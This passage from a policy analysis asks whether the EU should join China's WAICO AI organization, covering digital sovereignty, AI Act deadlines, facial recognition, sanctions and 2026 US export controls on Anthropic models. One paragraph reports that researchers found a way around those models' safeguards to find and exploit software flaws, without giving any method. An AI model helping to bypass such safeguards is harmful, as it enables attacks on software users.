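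The two sides differ more over what governments owe each other. China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and it opposes "drawing ideological lines" to hold others back. It also says that a country supplying AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. On this view, the supplier's government has no reason to object if another government uses imported software to watch its critics and local law allows it. The Initiative also appeals to international law, democracy and freedom, but it doesn't name anyone who could hold a government to them.

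In July 2026, in the week after the signing ceremony, China took a second text to a UN meeting in New York, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). It introduces the principle of digital sovereignty, under which each country may choose its own path in AI and its own AI products. China adds that "No country should be forced to take sides," clearly a message to Washington. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents the principle as the next step after cyber sovereignty, China's older idea that each state governs the internet within its own borders.

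Europeans also use the phrase "digital sovereignty," but as Stanciuc notes, they mostly mean control over their own infrastructure and data. A Dutch official who wants fewer American cloud contracts and a Chinese diplomat who wants less foreign criticism of censorship could both say they are defending digital sovereignty. They could sign a joint statement supporting it while understanding the term differently.

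The AI Act is a law with penalties, while China's two texts are statements of policy. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few uses of AI, including social scoring, software that reads emotions at work or school, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build databases. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. China states a general opposition to the misuse of AI and leaves each country to decide which uses to forbid.

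But much of the Act does not apply yet. The strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to a Council announcement in *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

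The delay would be awkward for the EU at WAICO. If the organization began work on standards in 2027, European officials would be urging other countries to adopt requirements that European companies did not yet have to meet. The bans would be easier to defend because they already apply.

### Police and facial recognition

The two sides' rules on live facial recognition, for example, differ widely. Police use this software to compare each face that passes a street camera with a list of wanted people. The EU's AI Act bans this with exceptions, while China's main rule on it is in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

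| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| When police may use it | To find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes | When public security requires it |
| Who must approve | A judge or independent authority; in an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours | The law requires no approval from a court |
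| What must happen first | The member state must pass a law allowing it, and police must assess the effect on people's rights | Operators must put up signs and assess the effect on personal data |
| Limits on using a match | Police may not take a decision that harms someone on the basis of the match alone | Police may use the images only for public security, unless the person consents |

China also has rules on facial recognition, and since June 2025 it has barred the devices from places such as hotel rooms and public toilets. The main difference is that a European judge can refuse the police, while Chinese police largely decide for themselves what security requires. ANSA (2023) reported that Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová, visiting Beijing in 2023, raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, the region where China has used mass surveillance against Uyghurs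 and other Muslims.

European law has gaps too. The ban covers only live use. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk, so its requirement that police get approval for such searches is among the rules the EU postponed to December 2027. The Act also exempts national security.

Membership of WAICO would not change either set of rules. No known part of the treaty governs how police may use cameras, and digital sovereignty as China describes it would leave that choice to each state. Technical standards are harder to separate from politics. Engineers could agree on a way to measure how often a facial recognition system mistakes a stranger for a suspect, and an accurate system harms fewer innocent people. But the same standard would also help a government that wanted to find protesters. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were already proposing facial recognition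 standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy.

### Legitimacy and influence

The fullest argument against WAICO from a European point of view comes from Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-speech group ARTICLE 19. Writing for CEIAS, he argues that institutions gain influence by bringing governments together, training officials, setting standards and building networks. Over time, what they teach becomes accepted as good practice. In his view, WAICO only has to make China's approach seem normal to its members, who can then promote it in more important forums, without replacing the UN or any other body. Caster thinks this approach amounts to "deference to state control of information" and makes authoritarian technology look like an acceptable alternative to systems based on rights.

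Some evidence supports the first steps of this argument. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, proposed using the Global AI Governance Initiative as a guiding framework for writing standards, according to SESEC. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the rights group HRIC (2026) reported in July that Chinese models still reflected political restrictions. A ministry that adopts one of these models for schools could unintentionally import some of the restrictions. Because the weights are open, the ministry could retrain the model, but only if it noticed the problem.

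Caster also objects to who China thinks should take part. China prefers talks between governments to "multistakeholder" ones, which also include companies, researchers and campaigners. In its position paper, China accepts "participation of all stakeholders" but wants to uphold "the leading role of the government". Speaking for the EU at the UN dialogue in Geneva, Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, called effective multistakeholder participation essential and said that the EU's approach was "grounded in international human rights law", according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Both China and the EU believe that governments should regulate technology companies, so they disagree mostly about whether independent critics should take part in the talks.

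Chinese scholars see universal principles like the EU's as a risk in themselves. In Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), the scholar Xin argues that countries should deal with universal technical risks together while respecting cultural diversity, "rather than enforcing a singular ideological template". This is a reasonable point about school lessons or a chatbot's tone, but a poor defence of censorship, because people who disagree with their government are also part of a country's diversity.

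The obvious reply to Caster is that the EU would have more influence inside WAICO than outside. European governments made a similar argument when they joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2015, with mixed results. In its early years, the bank financed many projects jointly with the World Bank and other established lenders, often under those lenders' environmental rules. European shareholders had asked for high standards, but the bank also needed a good credit rating, so it is hard to know how much their pressure mattered. In 2023 the bank's Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and Canada froze its dealings with the bank while investigating the claim.

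The EU would have less leverage at WAICO than European governments had as founders of the bank, because it did not help draft the treaty and would probably have one vote at most.

The EU could also gain influence through its expertise. It has officials who have spent years writing and applying an AI law, which few other governments have. It could offer trainers or bring its own methods to a working group on testing. In its position paper, China called for global standards for testing the risk levels of large models. Veronika Blablová thinks the organization could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. Europe would benefit because many of the same models will be used there, but nobody has proposed such a programme.

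Caster himself describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" so far. While that remains true, the EU would lose little by staying out, and its membership would mainly give China a success to announce. The EU will have more reason to join, and China more reason to accommodate it, if WAICO starts to write standards that other countries adopt. The EU would therefore do better to wait until WAICO has work it can influence. Caster's warning would still apply to full membership, but much less to sending an official who attends as an observer and reports back.

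### Access to AI models

A more practical argument for closer ties with China is that Europe depends heavily on American AI and could lose access to it quickly, as it did with two models in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

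An American company had reportedly prompted the order by warning officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that people could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The concern had nothing to do with Europe, but the order made no exception for allies. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

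Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the company announced that the government had lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). European users had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

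In response, European politicians from the centre to the far right called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), described the order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs. The Commission was milder: its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and the Commission saw another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, Euronews (2026) reported.

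IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that Washington pulled a "kill switch" on Europe and treats the affair as a security problem that needed better rules. It still criticizes the order for sorting people by nationality, since an American criminal could use what a French security researcher could not. Both points seem right. The United States did not set out to hurt Europe, but a company in Lyon that had built its product on Fable 5 had the same problem regardless of US intent.

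Mayer Brown notes that the June order treated remote use of software as an export, a departure from longstanding US practice. At least one Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order. If courts accept the new reading, Washington could use it again to restrict almost any American AI service. Also in June, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed giving only trusted allies access to American models, according to Quartz. EU countries would probably qualify, but their access would depend on remaining on the list of trusted allies.

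WAICO membership would not have kept the American models running. Europeans could have switched to Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without joining WAICO. For a customer worried about losing access, the main advantage of open weights is that nobody can remotely switch off a copy running on the customer's own computers. The customer still needs chips, most of them American, and has to make up for the weak safeguards of some Chinese models. If it sells a product in Europe, it must also comply with the AI Act.

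Users can keep running the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but they would still depend on China for newer ones. If China stopped releasing its best models abroad, as media reports suggest it might, WAICO members could conceivably get better terms than other countries. That would be a strong reason for the EU to join, but the known parts of the treaty don't promise it.

It is doubtful that China would be a more stable and predictable partner for Europe than the United States, though Blablová suggests it could look like one after Washington's sudden changes of policy. China introduced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that it almost monopolizes, and later suspended them, according to the programme for the EU Delegation to China's *2nd EU-China Conference*. Both China and the United States have shown that they will restrict access to what others depend on. Europe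 would be safer using AI models from several countries, including its own, and it can do this without joining the organization.

### Sanctioned governments and future EU members

Joining would put the EU alongside some governments it is trying to isolate. Russia, Belarus and Iran have signed WAICO's agreement and are under EU sanctions. Serbia and Georgia have signed too, and both are candidates for EU membership.

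Sanctions do not stop the EU from belonging to the same organization as a sanctioned country. The EU and Russia both belong to the World Trade Organization and the ITER fusion project, to which Russia has kept delivering parts since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU also deals with Iran and Belarus at the UN, and it would mostly harm itself by leaving every organization that includes a sanctioned country.

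WAICO is a harder case because it exists to spread AI technology, which the EU is trying to keep from Russia. EU sanctions ban exports of advanced chips and many other technologies to Russia, along with related technical help. Since October 2025 they have also covered AI and high-performance computing services. A general lecture on AI policy with Russian officials in the audience would probably be legal, but a joint research project that gave a Russian institute European software or computing time might not be. The Commission ended cooperation with Russian public bodies in the EU's own research programmes in 2022, and resuming it through WAICO would seem inconsistent with that decision.

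As a full member, the EU would need a way to stay out of particular projects and to keep its dues from funding them. It is not known whether the treaty allows either. An observer could choose which workshops to attend. Taking part would still have a political drawback, because the EU has been pressing China to take concrete steps over Russia's war, and an organization that brings China and Russia closer together on technology does not help that effort.

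Serbia and Georgia raise a different problem because candidates are expected to bring their foreign policy into line with the EU's as they approach membership. Serbia, which has been negotiating since 2014, also has to align its positions in international organizations. Georgia became a candidate in December 2023, but its bid has stalled, and its government said in 2024 that it would not pursue talks until 2028.

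Neither country has clearly broken this duty by signing, because the EU has no common position on WAICO. Caster still calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" and wants Europe to watch which states sign next. The EU could ask candidates to hold off on ratifying, or to stay out of work on standards that might conflict with the AI Act. A candidate that joined the EU would have to apply the Act anyway and resolve any conflict between EU law and its WAICO commitments.

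Joining WAICO would make these requests harder for the EU, since it could hardly tell Serbia to keep its distance from an organization that the EU itself was joining. But it could coordinate with Serbia inside WAICO, as it does with candidates in other international bodies. Much depends on whether the EU sees WAICO as a rival system or as a training agency with some members it objects to, and its governments have not yet said.

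Georgia has also hedged. In September, two months after signing WAICO's agreement, it signed the joint declaration of the American-sponsored AI Opportunity Partnership, the Tbilisi news site Georgian Times (2026) reported. The United States therefore accepted a partner that had already signed up with China, which makes the warning in its draft letter look less like settled policy. The EU has more to lose from American displeasure than Georgia does, but the United States would also find it harder to turn the EU away.

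### Channels the EU already has

The EU and China have their own forum for AI, the High-level Digital Dialogue. They agreed to set it up in September 2020 and held the first meeting that month. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the second to September 2023. It is unclear whether there has been a third.

At the second meeting, in Beijing, Jourová and Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing discussed platform and data regulation, AI, research, cross-border flows of industrial data and the safety of products sold online, according to EEAS's *EU-China* (2023). The Commission explained its digital laws, including the draft AI Act, and China described its own policies. The Commission also complained that European companies struggled to get their own industrial data out of China, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue*. Jourová wanted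 to engage China in designing effective international AI governance, despite the two sides' very different approaches.

This format has advantages that WAICO would lack. The EU helps to set the agenda and can raise Xinjiang or industrial data with a senior Chinese leader without 37 other governments present. But three years passed between the first two meetings, and neither is known to have produced an agreement on AI. The two sides could meet more often without WAICO, and a larger organization is unlikely to help if the problem is that they disagree.

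Lower-level contacts are more regular. In May 2026 the EU's delegation in Beijing held a conference where a Commission official responsible for international digital policy joined a panel with Shi Lina of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy is the state institute behind the July initiative to pool AI testing methods. A panel discussion doesn't settle anything, but it shows that European officials can meet their Chinese counterparts without WAICO.

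CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organizations, run a joint committee that writes the technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers, so Chinese companies that want to sell AI in Europe have good reason to monitor the committee's work.

The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to CEN-CENELEC, he and other European participants discussed testing methods and possible cooperation with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese committee for AI standards. These talks took place in the week WAICO was founded, and the Europeans didn't have to sign anything to take part. CEN-CENELEC reported no agreement from the talks.

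The established global standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are a better place than WAICO for the EU to reach binding technical compromises. In *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, published in October 2024, John Seaman of the French institute Ifri recommended that countries send international work on AI standards through these two bodies. That advice has become more relevant since then, because WAICO did not exist at the time. He also called for clearer rules on how foreigners can take part in each side's domestic standards work. China takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and so do many European countries, each with its own vote.

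These channels lack most of WAICO's other signatories. Officials from Laos or Lesotho rarely shape AI standards at ISO, and they have no part in a dialogue between the EU and China. WAICO might bring them together several times a year, while their governments are deciding which AI systems to buy. That is the best reason for the EU to seek a seat there, though it could also reach these countries through its own aid programmes and the UN dialogue. The EU would probably gain more goodwill by offering good training of its own than by attending China's.

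Britain has proposed another forum, which may suit the EU better. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. WAICO's known programme mostly lacks the first three.

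The EU, the United States and China are all full members of the G20, so the EU would not need to amend a treaty or choose between Washington and Beijing. Four WAICO signatories besides China also belong: Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. It will be hard to get governments that see their AI companies as national assets to accept independent checks. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and the EU backed a much vaguer statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.
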